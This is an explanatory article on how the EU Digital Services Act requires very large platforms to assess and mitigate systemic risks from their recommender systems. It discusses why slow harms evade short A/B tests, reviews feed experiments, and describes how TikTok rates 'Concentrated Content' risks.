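# Systemic risk assessments of recommender systems under the EU Digital Services Act

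## What must very large platforms do about their recommender systems?

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is a European Union regulation on companies that host and distribute what other people post or sell online. The European Parliament and the Council signed it on 19 October 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/2065. Many of its duties apply to platforms of any size, but others apply only to the largest services, such as TikTok, Instagram and YouTube. Providers of these services must assess every year what harm the service may do to society, including through its recommender system, which picks what each user sees next. They must also reduce the harm they find.

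The Official Journal of the European Union (2022) contains the text of the Digital Services Act. Its numbered articles set out the duties. The recitals before them explain the lawmakers' intentions and guide interpretation, but create no duties. EUR-Lex (2026), the EU's legal database, lists the regulation as in force, with a March 2026 correction that does not change the English version.

### What a recommender system does

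A recommender system is the algorithm that selects what a user sees and in which order. TikTok's For You feed is one. A large platform holds far more items than anyone could look through, so the system typically first narrows the stock to a list of candidates. A model then estimates, for each candidate, how this particular user would react to it. The platform combines the estimates into a score and sorts by it. In a much simplified form:

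score = w₁ × P(user watches to the end) + w₂ × P(user presses "like")

P stands for a predicted probability, and the weights w are numbers that the company chooses. Suppose video A has a 60% chance of a full viewing and a 2% chance of a like, while video B has 30% and 10%. With a weight of 1 on full viewings and 2 on likes, A scores 0.64 and B scores 0.50, so A goes first. If the company raises the weight on likes to 5, the scores become 0.70 and 0.80, and B goes first. The user gets a different feed even though nobody has removed a video or changed a content rule. Over thousands of such choices a month, the weights matter a good deal.

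Viewing time, likes, shares and comments are engagement signals, which recommender systems treat as signs of interest. Platforms rely on them partly because users produce them constantly and without extra effort, whereas very few users fill in satisfaction surveys. Platforms can also show more advertisements when users spend longer on the service, and recital 79 of the DSA describes the design of very large services as "generally optimised to benefit their often advertising-driven business models". Engagement signals do not distinguish between kinds of attention. A teenager who watches a video about dieting to the end may be curious, bored or unwell, but the system records the same viewing time in each case.

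### Which services fall under the duty

Article 33 sets the threshold for a very large online platform (VLOP) at 45 million average monthly active users in the EU, about a tenth of the Union's population. Under recital 77, anyone who views or listens to content counts as an active user, even if they have no account and click on nothing. Platforms must publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the Commission, the EU's executive, then decides whether to designate the service as a VLOP. If a company reports nothing, the Commission can use other information. Search engines of the same size have the same special duties. The duties begin four months after the Commission notifies the company and end only after the service has stayed below the threshold continuously for a year.

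The test measures how many people a platform reaches, which is only a rough indicator of risk. A platform with 40 million users and a much more aggressive feed design is exempt from the yearly assessment, although Article 28 still requires every platform open to minors to protect their privacy, safety and security.

### The yearly risk assessment

Under Article 34(1) the provider must "diligently identify, analyse and assess any systemic risks" in the Union that stem from the design or functioning of the service, its algorithms included, or from the way people use it. Four groups of risk must appear in the assessment:

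- the spread of illegal content;
- negative effects on fundamental rights, among them privacy, freedom of expression, non-discrimination, consumer protection and the rights of the child;
- negative effects on civic discourse, elections and public security;
- negative effects in relation to gender-based violence, public health and minors, and serious negative consequences for a person's physical and mental well-being.

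The article covers "actual or foreseeable" effects for the last three groups. That phrase matters for slow harms, which build through repeated exposure and become visible only after months or years. A provider cannot wait for damage to show up in its figures if it could have foreseen it. The article leaves open how much evidence makes a harm foreseeable.

The DSA also lists systemic risks without defining "systemic". Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, contrast this with EU financial law, which defines systemic risk as a risk of disruption to the financial system with potentially serious consequences for the wider economy. They cite earlier criticism that an open list, though flexible, exposes the concept to political pressure and to bargaining with the companies. The companies are the first to interpret the list's broad headings.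 Jóźwiak (2024), in *The wait is (almost) over! First risk assessment and audit reports*, called this a "first mover advantage" and reported a worry that companies would concentrate on risks that do not threaten their business models. She was writing days before the first reports came out, so this was a prediction about incentives.

Article 34(2) lists five factors whose influence on each risk the provider must consider. The first is "the design of their recommender systems and any other relevant algorithmic system", and the others are content moderation, the terms and conditions, the selection of advertisements, and data practices. The provider must therefore examine the feed as a possible cause under every risk category, rather than as a category of its own. This includes examining whether the ranking spreads illegal posts faster, treats some groups worse, or harms the well-being of the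 people who use the feed most.

The recitals extend the assessment beyond prohibited posts. Under recital 84, platforms should also consider information that is legal but contributes to a systemic risk, and their assessments should reflect any part algorithmic amplification plays. Recital 83 covers interface design that may stimulate behavioural addiction, and recital 81 covers design that exploits the inexperience of minors. A feed can therefore pose a systemic risk even if every video in it is lawful and follows the platform's own rules.

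The Act gives little guidance on how to weigh risks. Providers must consider severity and probability, and recital 79 suggests looking at how many people an effect could reach, whether it is irreversible, and how hard it would be to restore the earlier situation. The Act provides no scale, formula or common unit for doing this. Providers must keep the supporting documents for at least three years, so that later assessments can build on earlier ones and show how a risk has evolved. Recital 85 counts data on the testing of algorithms among these documents. Three years is short for a harm that might take five to appear, but providers may keep the documents for longer.

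### Before a risky new function goes live

Article 34(1) requires providers to assess risks at least once a year, and also before deploying any function that is "likely to have a critical impact" on those risks. The best-known case concerns TikTok Lite, an app with a rewards programme that TikTok launched in France and Spain. On 22 April 2024, as Jóźwiak recounts, the Commission opened proceedings because it believed that TikTok had launched the programme without first assessing its risks and that it might encourage addictive behaviour. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU and not to launch a similar one, and the Commission made these commitments binding.

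A separate app with a rewards programme is an easy case, but ranking changes are harder. Platforms adjust their feeds all the time, and a long run of small adjustments may alter what people see more than any one launch does, even if nobody would call any single adjustment critical. Official documents also word the threshold differently. The European Commission's published questions and answers on the audit reports describe the trigger as functions "likely to have an impact on the risks", without the word "critical". Under that looser wording, far more changes to a feed would need an assessment first, but the regulation is the binding text, and it includes the word "critical".

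### Reducing the risks

Once a provider has identified a risk, Article 35 requires it to adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures" tailored to that risk, with particular regard to fundamental rights. The article lists eleven examples, two of which directly concern the feed: adapting the design or functioning of the service, and testing and adapting algorithmic systems, including recommender systems. Recital 88 adds that providers may need to correct the criteria used in their recommendations, which in the simplified formula above means changing the weights or the signals.

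But the listed measures are all ones that a provider "may" take, and they include rewriting the terms and conditions, awareness campaigns and parental controls as well as redesigning the ranking. No article bans engagement signals or prescribes what a feed should optimise for. A provider that finds that its recommender is a cause of harm must act effectively, but it is initially free to choose how.

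The requirements that mitigation measures be reasonable, proportionate and effective can conflict. Under recital 86, proportionality depends on the provider's economic capacity and the need to avoid unnecessary restrictions on the use of the service, with particular consideration for freedom of expression. A company can therefore argue that a weaker measure is the proportionate one. But effectiveness depends on results, and under recital 90, providers should rely on the best available scientific insights and test their assumptions with the groups most affected. For example, a company that claims a new "take a break" reminder works would seem to need some evidence that users take breaks in response.

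### Checks from outside, and choices for users

Under Article 37, every provider of a very large platform must pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor checks compliance with all the due-diligence duties in the regulation's third chapter, including the risk assessment, and gives an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". If the auditor cannot reach a view on some element, the audit report must explain why. Any opinion other than "positive" comes with recommendations, and the provider has one month to adopt a report that sets out how it will follow them or justifies why it will not. A separate legal act sets the audit standards.

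Article 27 requires online platforms in general, not only very large ones, to set out the main parameters of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. This must include the criteria that matter most in determining what a user sees and the reasons for their relative importance. If a platform offers several ways of ordering the feed, users must be able to switch between them at any time from the place where the feed appears. A sentence such as "we consider the videos you watch and like" would name some criteria but not reveal their weights, which the article does not clearly require platforms to disclose.

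Article 38 adds a duty for very large services only. For each of their recommender systems, they must offer at least one option that does not rely on profiling, which EU data protection law defines as the automated use of personal data to evaluate things like a person's interests or behaviour. Common options are a chronological feed of accounts the user follows and a list of what is popular in the country. The option need not be the default, so users who never open the menu stay on the personalised feed. The article therefore mainly protects people who already suspect that the feed is bad for them.

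Under Article 40, the Commission can demand the data it needs to check compliance, and so can the Digital Services Coordinator, the national regulator in the country where the provider has its EU base. Both can also require the provider to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems. Researchers vetted by the coordinator can obtain non-public data to study systemic risks and the effects of mitigation measures.

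### Publication, redactions and fines

Providers send their reports to the Commission and the coordinator as soon as they complete them, but under Article 42(4) they have three months from receipt of the audit report to publish the results of the risk assessment, the mitigation measures, the audit report, their reply to the auditor's recommendations and information about any consultations they held with outsiders.

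Article 42(5) lets the provider remove information from the public version of a report on four grounds: confidentiality, significant vulnerabilities in the security of the service, public security, and harm to users. Regulators still receive the complete version, with reasons for each removal. The European Commission says that redactions should be rare and visible, for instance as blacked-out text, that a company cannot declare a whole risk assessment confidential, and that an unjustified redaction may breach the regulation. Albert (2024) reports in *DSA risk assessment reports* that TikTok and X blacked out blocks of text in the first release, while most other services marked no omissions. Albert could not tell whether those services had left anything out without marking it. Alongside a charitable explanation for the lack of marked redactions, Albert offered a cynical one, that the reports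 may have been too vague to contain much worth hiding.

Article 74 allows the Commission to fine a provider up to 6% of its total worldwide annual turnover for an intentional or negligent breach, and up to 1% for wrong or misleading answers to its requests for information. In setting the amount, it considers the gravity and duration of the breach, among other things. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings on the suspected breach and allow at least 14 days for a reply. A company that breaches the special duties must also draw up an action plan and commit to an independent audit of how it carries the plan out. For a recommender system, this may matter more than the fine. The Commission can also accept binding commitments and close a case without a fine, as it did over TikTok Lite.

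### One full cycle, and the fifteen-month wait

The Commission designated the first 19 services on 25 April 2023. Sources differ by a few days on the later dates because Jóźwiak counts from the date of designation, while the Commission counts from the day each company acknowledged receipt of the decision. The ranges in the table cover both.

| Step | Article | Date for the April 2023 group |
|---|---|---|
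| The Commission designates the services | 33 | 25 April 2023 |
| Special duties begin; first risk assessment due | 33, 34 | 25 August to 4 September 2023 |
| First audit report due; second risk assessment due | 37, 34 | 25 August to 4 September 2024 |
| Company replies to the auditor's recommendations | 37 | within one month of receiving them |
| Publication due | 42 | 25 November to 4 December 2024 |

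The public, unlike regulators, had to wait fifteen months to read the first risk assessments, which platforms carried out in late August 2023 and published in late November 2024. The law creates this delay by allowing twelve months for the first audit report and three more for publication. Most of the published reports covered September 2022 to August 2023, as Albert notes, so the earliest events in them were more than two years old by the time outsiders could read about them.

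The companies did not have to publish those first assessments. The European Commission interpreted Article 42(4) as requiring them to publish the 2024 assessment with the 2024 audit, but only encouraged them to publish the 2023 assessment. When someone asked the Commission for one large social media platform's 2023 report, it refused, citing an exception in the EU's rules on access to documents. The European Ombudsman (2026), who examines complaints against EU institutions, found maladministration in that case, but the decision came in May 2026 on a complaint from September 2024.

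In later years the wait should shrink to about three months, because the company publishes its newest assessment when the audit is due. That assessment may cover a period the auditor has not yet examined, so a reader may be comparing the company's assessment of one year with an audit of the year before. The European Commission accepts this mismatch, reasoning that all the documents will eventually be public.

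### Which report belongs to which year

Agence Europe's *Major online platforms publish their first DSA assessment reports* (2024) reports that on 26 November 2024 the Commission announced that the 19 services must now publish their first annual reports. By Albert's count, 19 of the 25 services then under the regime published risk assessments between 22 November and 4 December. Most published only the 2023 assessment, but Meta (for Facebook and Instagram), AliExpress and Wikipedia published only the 2024 one, and Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest published both. Services that the Commission designated later, including Pornhub, Temu and Shein, follow later schedules.

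So "the first reports" can mean documents from two different years, and a comparison of Instagram with TikTok from that first batch sets a 2024 assessment against a 2023 one. The safe way to number them is by the year in which the company made the assessment:

- Year 1 reports date from 2023. Most of those that are public came out in late November and early December 2024.
- Year 2 reports date from 2024. Seven services published theirs in that same window; Albert expected the others to follow, without a firm date.
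- Year 3 reports date from 2025. For the April 2023 group the yearly cycle put publication at around the end of November 2025.

The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, a civil-liberties group, counts rounds in the same way. Its review in EDRi's *Five lessons from three years of risk assessments* (March 2026) covers three rounds, from 2023 to 2025, although there had been only two rounds of publication by then.

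### Checking the process or checking the harm

Process-based assessment is oversight that checks whether a company looked for risks and acted on them with due care, while outcome monitoring tracks whether harm rises or falls.

The DSA mainly regulates the process platforms follow rather than the results they achieve. It requires them to "identify", "analyse" and "assess" risks and "put in place" mitigation measures, and auditors check compliance with those duties. Articles 34 and 35 set no indicator that every platform must report, such as the share of minors who use a feed past midnight, and no maximum level of harm. Some provisions do allow for oversight of results. Researchers have a right to study the effects of mitigation measures, under recital 85 successive assessments should show how risks evolve, and, most importantly, Article 35 requires mitigation measures to be "effective". A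 provider can satisfy much of the rest with careful documentation. Whether it must also show that its feed now harms fewer people depends on how strictly auditors and the Commission apply the word "effective".

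## Why do some harms from recommender systems appear late?

Some harms from recommender systems appear late because they build up in steps so small that users may not notice them. A user might lose a little sleep each night, or think slightly worse of strangers each month, and still appear in the company's figures as a loyal customer. If a ranking change spreads more illegal posts, the platform can count them within days, but slow harms can't be counted that early. Until they can be measured, no one can show that a change to the feed has reduced the number of people harmed.

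### How a feed can pass every test and still do harm

Platforms usually judge a change to the feed by an A/B test, a randomised experiment in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. Suppose a platform gives viewing time more weight in its ranking and tests this for two weeks. Users of the new version watch more, press "like" more and return more often, so the platform gives it to everyone. A year later, its users sleep worse and feel worse than they would have with the old feed. The test results were correct, but the harm took more than two weeks to develop. Harm can be delayed like this in at least four ways.

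One reason some harms appear late is feedback between user behaviour and recommendations. The system learns from what users watch, which is partly a result of what it recommended earlier. If dieting videos make up 5% of a user's feed and the user lingers on them a little, the system might respond by raising their share by a twentieth of its current level each week. After two weeks the share would be 5.5%, which hardly anyone would notice, but after a year it would be 63%. A real system would probably limit repetition before then, but the example shows how a rabbit hole can form, in which increasingly similar recommendations cause harm through repetition even where each item is permitted.

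Luo, Yao and Zhang (2026), in *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions*, studied feedback of this kind on one of China's largest short-video platforms. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers to go to bed. For a week in spring 2022, between 1 and 5 a.m., the platform added a small bonus to these videos' ranking scores for a random tenth of its users. The bonus ended for each user once one of the videos had appeared in their feed. Treated users' late-night use rose by 14.75% and their total use by 2.18%, and their engagement stayed higher for several weeks after the campaign. Luo and colleagues think that the users' response to the celebrities revealed a taste the system had underestimated, and that the system then recommended more videos to match it.

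The random assignment makes the rise itself credible. The explanation is less certain, because the researchers inferred it from later changes in the feed's content. They measured app use, not sleep or health, and describe part of the outcome as a better match between the feed and users' tastes. Even so, a company that judged the campaign by the number of reminders delivered would have considered it a success.

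Harm can also depend on total exposure. On the platform that Luo and colleagues studied, a typical feed serves about 400 videos a day. If one in a hundred promotes an unhealthy body ideal, the user receives 4 a day, 56 in two weeks and 1,460 in a year. If the effect on body image depends on the total, a two-week test covers only about 4% of a year's exposure.

Some harms appear late because habits take time to form. Isola (2026), in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under the DSA*, compares the feed to a slot machine. Users are more likely to keep going because they don't know when the next good video or "like" will come. Over time, this repetition may weaken their ability to stop. In February 2026, the Commission named infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations, among other features, in preliminary findings against TikTok. Engagement signals do not distinguish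 between users who enjoy the feed and those who find it hard to stop. Isola explains the psychology but does not measure how many users have this difficulty, so the mechanism is plausible but the size of its effect is unclear.

Fourth, a feed can affect people who do not use it. A newspaper that rewrites its headlines to do well in a feed changes them for everyone who reads the paper. In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) expect journalists, politicians and other creators to become more constructive if widely used rankings favour constructive posts. By the same reasoning, rankings that favour insults would lead creators to be more insulting. These effects appear late because creators need time to learn what a feed favours, and their audiences need time to react.

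At Facebook, a ranking formula that raised user activity at first lowered it later. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) collected this case for a workshop of 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities. Facebook kept a random group of users on a formula with fewer "quality terms", which push down material such as clickbait. After a month, these users saw about 0.4% more posts and were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube lowered the ranking of "trashy" videos, viewing time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but it recovered and overtook that of the comparison group within three months. Most participants thought such reversals were rare, though more common for changes to content quality than for other changes.

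### Delay, comparison and missing data

Delay is the most obvious obstacle to measuring a slow harm. According to Sigerson and colleagues, a typical test lasts between three days and three months, and an earlier survey of 13 organisations found that most tests ran for two weeks or less. A large platform runs at least 10,000 experiments a year and cannot wait a year for each, so its analysts predict long-term effects from short-term results. For example, they might use a week of clicks and return visits to estimate the number of daily users six months later. Even if a company does wait, it keeps changing the feed in the meantime, so the version that caused a harm may no longer exist by the time the harm becomes visible.

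Another obstacle is that once a platform has given a change to everyone, nobody remains on the old feed to serve as a comparison group. People who do not use the service are a poor substitute because they also differ from users in age, free time and much else. Statistical corrections for these differences can fail badly. Sigerson and colleagues cite a 21-month advertising experiment at Pandora, an internet radio service, in which researchers compared the usual corrections with the experimental result. The corrected estimates were often biased and sometimes had the wrong sign.

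A platform can avoid part of this by keeping a holdout group, a set of users who stay on an unchanged or different feed for a long time. This is expensive, and companies tend to do it only for their most important changes. It also can't detect effects that reach both groups equally. Suppose a new feed makes public debate nastier, which lowers trust by 5 points among all citizens and by 1 more point among the people who use the feed. Comparing those users with the holdout group would show only the 1-point difference, because trust fell by the other 5 points in both groups.

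The third obstacle is that platforms do not log the relevant outcomes. Their logs can show that somebody scrolled until two in the morning, but not whether that person slept badly or trusts their neighbours less. Measuring these outcomes requires surveys, and people stop answering them. In the experiment by Stray and colleagues, 17,095 people installed the researchers' software, and the last survey drew 3,739 responses. The people who do worst may also leave the platform. Sigerson and colleagues warn that short tests include too many very active users and can miss those who do not open the app during the test.

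A company that overcomes one of these obstacles still faces the others. Five years of viewing-time logs would not show how users feel. Monthly surveys could measure that, but the company would still need to know how those users would have felt with a different feed.

### A worked example

Suppose that a new feed lowers users' well-being by 0.05 standard deviations over a year. This is a small drop, which would move a person from the middle of the population to about the 48th percentile. Suppose also that the decline is steady, so half of it has happened after six months.

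The number of people needed in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / δ²

Here σ is the standard deviation and δ is the difference between the groups at the end of the test. The value 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level, at which tests of a feed with no effect would give a false alarm one time in twenty. The value 0.84 comes from 80% power, at which tests would detect a real effect of size δ four times out of five.

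With σ set to 1, a year-long test needs 2 × 2.80² / 0.05² = 15.68 / 0.0025, or about 6,270 people per group. After two weeks only 2/52 of the harm has happened, so δ is about 0.0019. The effect is 26 times smaller, and because the formula squares it, a two-week test needs 26² = 676 times as many people.

| Length of test | Harm by the end (standard deviations) | People needed per group |
|---|---|---|
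| 2 weeks | 0.0019 | 4.2 million |
| 13 weeks | 0.0125 | 100,000 |
| 26 weeks | 0.025 | 25,000 |
| 52 weeks | 0.05 | 6,270 |

A very large platform could plausibly compare viewing time with 4.2 million people per group, since it logs viewing time for every user. To compare well-being, it would have to persuade 8.4 million people across both groups to fill in a survey.

The calculation assumes that the company randomly assigns people to two equal groups, surveys each person once at the end, and finds the same spread of scores in both groups. It also assumes that everyone answers and stays on their assigned feed, and that one person's feed does not affect anyone else. Some of these assumptions are too optimistic. If 15% of the people on the new feed switch back to the old one, the measured difference shrinks to 85% of its true size and the year-long test needs about 8,700 people per group.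 Adding a survey at the start cuts the required numbers by about half if people's first and last answers correlate at 0.7.

The assumption that harm grows in a straight line matters more than any of these. Sigerson and colleagues report that on social media, the effect of a ranking change on the number of daily users takes around a month to reach half its final size. If well-being followed a similar curve and ended up 0.05 lower, more than a quarter of the harm would happen within two weeks, and a two-week test would need about 73,000 people per group instead of 4.2 million. Nobody knows which curve well-being follows. Harm could also be absent for months and then appear quickly, in which case a two-week test could not detect it with any realistic number of people.

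### What experiments on real feeds have found

In the largest early experiments, run on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election, academics worked with Meta to replace some users' algorithmic feeds with chronological ones. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) recount in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that people with chronological feeds used the platforms less and saw different political content, but the academics detected no effect on their political attitudes. Other experiments in the same project reduced reshared posts or posts from like-minded sources, also without a detectable effect on attitudes. Allcott, Stroud and Tucker (2025) report a more drastic intervention from the same election, in which users deactivated their accounts for six weeks.

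These results are now historical. *Platform-Independent Experiments on Social Media*, a commentary in *Science*, warns that later changes to a platform may invalidate earlier findings and that platforms rarely collaborate on such experiments. Researchers have since found ways to work without the platforms' help. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, built a browser extension that reorders posts on X (formerly Twitter) before the user sees them. *Science* published the work in 2025 under another title. Stray and colleagues extended the technique to three platforms. Gauthier and colleagues paid people to stay on one of X's two existing feed settings.

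| Experiment | What the researchers or platform changed | Duration | People analysed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allcott and colleagues | Users deactivated Facebook or Instagram before the 2020 election | Six weeks; one week for the control group | 19,857 on Facebook; 15,585 on Instagram | Emotional state better by 0.060 standard deviations (Facebook) and 0.041 (Instagram) |
| Luo and colleagues | Ranking bonus for sleep reminders, 2022 | One week, with about two months of tracking | 200,000 | Late-night use up 14.75% |
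| Gauthier and colleagues | Algorithmic or chronological feed on X, 2023 | About seven weeks | 4,965 | More conservative views after a switch to the algorithm; no significant change after a switch away from it |
| Piccardi and colleagues | Hostile political posts on X moved down or up, 2024 | Seven days, after a three-day baseline | 1,256 | Feelings toward the other party 2.1 degrees warmer or 2.5 degrees colder, out of 100 |
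| Stray and colleagues | Five alternative rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X, 2024–25 | Six months | 9,386 | Polarisation down 0.027 standard deviations; no effect on well-being |

Piccardi and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of ranking. A language model scored each political post for eight attitudes, such as support for undemocratic practices or hostility to the other party, and a browser extension moved posts that expressed at least four of them. One experiment cut users' exposure to these posts by 91%, and a parallel one raised it by 23%. The two experiments shifted feelings toward the other party by nearly equal amounts in opposite directions. Users who saw fewer of these posts also reported less anger (by 5 points out of 100) and sadness (by 4 points) in short surveys placed inside the feed. The effect on emotions had disappeared by the survey after the experiment. The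 change in feelings toward the other party remained, but the researchers checked only the following day.

The experiment by Gauthier and colleagues is the most relevant to slow harm because it tested switching both to and from the algorithmic feed. Before it began, 76% of participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one. Chronological users whom the researchers moved to the algorithmic feed became 0.12 standard deviations more conservative on policy and current events than those who stayed. They also began to follow more conservative activists, which increased the number of posts from conservative accounts in their chronological feeds by about 60%. Moving existing users of the algorithmic feed to the chronological one changed neither their views nor the kinds of account they followed.

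This suggests another reading of the 2020 results. People in the "off" group had already spent years with an algorithm, which may have shaped whom they follow and what they think. Switching it off for some weeks may therefore reveal nothing, even if the algorithm had an effect. But the two directions of switching also involve different people. Someone who had actively chosen the chronological feed may react differently to an algorithm from someone who kept the default. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted their sample for age, education and other characteristics and found the same asymmetry, but they accept that unmeasured differences in personality could explain part of it.

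Stray and colleagues ran the longest of the ranking tests. They tested five rankings, three chosen by an expert panel from a competition and two added by the core team. One ranking inserted news from 95 credible and politically diverse sources, and another pushed constructive posts up and toxic ones down. Each of these two reduced polarisation by about 0.04 standard deviations. Across all five, daily time on X rose by 0.32 minutes while time on Facebook and Reddit fell slightly, so a less divisive feed did not always reduce the time people spent on a platform. However, participants reported somewhat worse experiences, and the browser extension that reranked their feeds could not do so on their phones, where most social media use happens.

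### From weeks to years

A randomised test lasting a week or two can establish that a particular change to a feed causes a particular reaction. It works well for quick reactions, such as anger at a post or extra viewing late at night, and it can also rule out a large immediate effect. How the same people will feel in three years depends on whether the reaction fades, persists or accumulates, and finding that out requires other evidence.

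Long-term effects can't be estimated by simply multiplying short-term ones. Piccardi and colleagues measured a change of 2.1 degrees after a week. At that rate, the change would be about 110 degrees after a year, on a scale that ends at 100. The effect must level off at some point, and the six-month experiment hints that this may happen early. In that experiment, Stray and colleagues found that the gap between people's feelings toward their own party and toward the other one shrank by about 1.5 degrees. The two experiments used different rankings and measures, so the comparison is rough, but it doesn't support the idea that such effects simply grow with time.

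Stray and colleagues cite evidence that users adjust to a new ranking within about three months, and conclude that their six-month study probably captured the final effect. This may be true of how individuals respond to a changed set of posts, but it cannot be true of how creators respond, because a few thousand scattered participants give newspapers no reason to change their headlines. Stray and colleagues acknowledge that their design cannot estimate such effects. Effects also did not always settle within three months in the cases that Sigerson and colleagues collected. Facebook's holdout result turned negative some time between one month and two years, and at Pandora some effects of advertising more than doubled between the second month and the end of the first year.

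Some outcomes may also take longer to change than others. Gauthier and colleagues found effects on opinions about current issues but none on party allegiance or on hostility between parties. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests in its summary that deeper political identities may take much longer to shift than an experiment of several weeks allows. That is a reasonable hypothesis, but the findings so far are also compatible with feeds never changing those identities.

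### The case that average effects are small

Sceptics can point to fairly consistent findings of little or no effect on well-being. Stray and colleagues found no effect after six months of altered feeds, and Gauthier and colleagues found none after seven weeks. Allcott and colleagues removed the whole service for six weeks, and the average emotional state of Facebook users improved by only 0.060 standard deviations. The researchers equate this to about 3.8% more people saying that they feel happy "often" instead of "sometimes" (Business Today, 2026). Changing only the ranking would probably have a smaller effect over the same period.

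Industry evidence also suggests that experimental results rarely reverse over time. Sigerson and colleagues cite an analysis of 200 Netflix tests in which the decision after two weeks would have matched the one after two months in 95% of cases. Microsoft researchers looked for experiments in which a significant result later became significant in the opposite direction and found none. The workshop's participants also suspected that the published literature exaggerates reversals because they make better stories.

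These are good reasons to doubt that most ranking changes cause a large delayed harm, but they are weaker evidence against a small one. The industry findings concern outcomes that companies log and care about, such as retention and activity, and a feed can keep its users while making them less happy. Sigerson and colleagues also note that teams tend to stop tests with very bad early results, so long-running tests are not a representative sample. They add that there is little systematic public evidence on how effects change over time.

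An experiment can also be too small to detect a real harm. Gauthier and colleagues estimated that well-being fell by 0.033 standard deviations among people who switched to the algorithm, but they could not distinguish this decline from zero. Their p-value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.07 in either direction, so the true effect could be a slight improvement, no change, or a harm larger than the 0.05 in the worked example.

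The deactivation experiments were large enough to come closer to the limit. According to NDTV, about 27% of participants deactivated for the full six weeks, while the rest, who served as the control group, deactivated for one. Northeastern University explains that the control group's week off helped rule out effects of the deactivation process itself. With groups of that size, and ignoring the gain from a baseline survey, the formula above gives a four-in-five chance of detecting an effect of about 0.045 on Facebook and 0.05 on Instagram. The Instagram estimate of 0.041 is below that threshold, and NDTV describes it as the less robust result.

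People who deactivate Facebook are no longer exposed to its ranking, but they also lose contact with friends, so the net effect of deactivation may understate the harm from the ranking. Six weeks away also may not undo the effects of ten years of use.

The remaining dispute is partly about what averages should be used for. An average decline of 0.05 standard deviations could mean that everyone feels very slightly worse, or that one user in twenty declines by a full standard deviation and nobody else changes. Allcott and colleagues found signs of uneven effects: women under 25 accounted for the Instagram effect and people over 35 for the Facebook effect. This analysis was exploratory and needs confirmation.

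On a very large platform, a small decline in every user's well-being can push many people into serious distress. If well-being follows a bell curve and 5% of users start below the threshold for serious distress, a uniform drop of 0.05 standard deviations raises that share to about 5.5%. On a service with 45 million users, the minimum for a very large platform, that is roughly 240,000 more people. It is hard to tell whether real feeds have an effect of this size, and harder still for teenagers, because Allcott, Piccardi, Stray and their colleagues all recruited only adults.

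## How does a platform turn its feed into a risk rating?

Platforms must rate harms that develop slowly every year, even if no one has measured them. Staff score each risk for severity and likelihood, then lower the score to allow for safeguards, much as other companies rate fire or fraud. Isola, in *How Have Platforms Addressed Addictive Design Under DSA*, found broadly this procedure in the 2023, 2024 and 2025 reports on TikTok, Facebook and Instagram. The result is a label such as "Medium", and the public reports contain little detail on how staff reached it.

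### From a list of risks to a label

The company first lists its risks and decides how finely to divide them. *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms* (Bernard, 2024) reports 122 individual risks in Meta's assessment of Facebook and 40 in Google's list for all its large services. TikTok used ten categories in 2023 and twelve in 2025.

Staff then judge the severity and probability of each risk. Together these give the inherent risk, the rating before the company counts its safeguards. They next assign the residual risk, which accounts for safeguards such as moderation, age limits and changes to the ranking. Some companies then sort their risks into tiers to decide which to work on first.

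Suppose a company scores severity and probability from 1 to 5 and multiplies them. It labels a result of up to 5 Low, up to 12 Medium, up to 16 Medium-High, and anything above that High. A feed risk with a severity of 4 and a probability of 4 scores 16, so its inherent risk is Medium-High. If the company judges that its safeguards lower the probability to 3, the score falls to 12 and the residual risk is Medium. But if the company had set the upper limit of Medium at 10, the residual risk would still be Medium-High. The scores are also only ranks, so multiplying them wrongly treats a severity of 4 as if it were known to be twice as bad as a severity of 2.

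The word "likely" also needs a definition. TikTok averaged 169.7 million monthly users in the EU in the first half of 2025, according to Music Business Worldwide's *TikTok tops 200 million monthly users in Europe*. With that many users, a harmful feed is almost certain to hurt somebody, even if it is unlikely to hurt any particular person. If it hurt one user in a thousand, it would hurt about 170,000 people. A company could call this risk rare or near-certain, depending on whether it meant the chance that a given user is hurt or the chance that anyone is.

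Inherent risk is hard to rate because the platform usually doesn't exist without safeguards. Google acknowledged this in its first published assessment, calling the step "theoretical, imprecise, and abstract" because it had long worked to reduce all these risks. The gap between the inherent and residual ratings is in effect the company's estimate of how much its safeguards reduce the risk. In 2023, as Bernard notes, TikTok rated only residual risk, so readers could not see that estimate. TikTok's 2025 report contains both ratings.

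### TikTok's rating for "Concentrated Content"

TikTok calls the material behind a rabbit hole "Concentrated Content." *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) covers the two places where TikTok's 2025 report discusses it. In Section 6 of the report, on the recommender system, TikTok accepts that recommendations based on a person's interests and past engagement may narrow what that person sees. It also accepts that repeated viewing may harm well-being even if every video complies with TikTok's Community Guidelines, and that recommender systems may contribute to extended use.

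TikTok was slow to arrive at this fairly full description of the mechanism. None of its ten risk categories in 2023 explicitly covered excessive use. In 2024, a few months after the Commission opened proceedings against it, TikTok added a category on age-appropriate content and online well-being. In 2025 it recast that category as a risk "related to online engagement". Isola suspects that regulatory pressure contributed to these changes, although TikTok does not say so.

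TikTok gives its ratings in Section 15, where it groups Concentrated Content with extended use, social comparison and dangerous online challenges under the broader category "Online Engagement Risks". It discusses minors (users with a declared age of 13 to 17) separately from adults. For adults, it attributes the risk to "the way some Adult Users use the Platform", which seems inconsistent with Section 6, where the recommender is part of the cause.

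| Step | TikTok's 2025 rating for all online engagement risks |
|---|---|
| Severity | Medium-High |
| Probability | Likely |
| Inherent risk | Medium-High |
| Residual risk | Medium |

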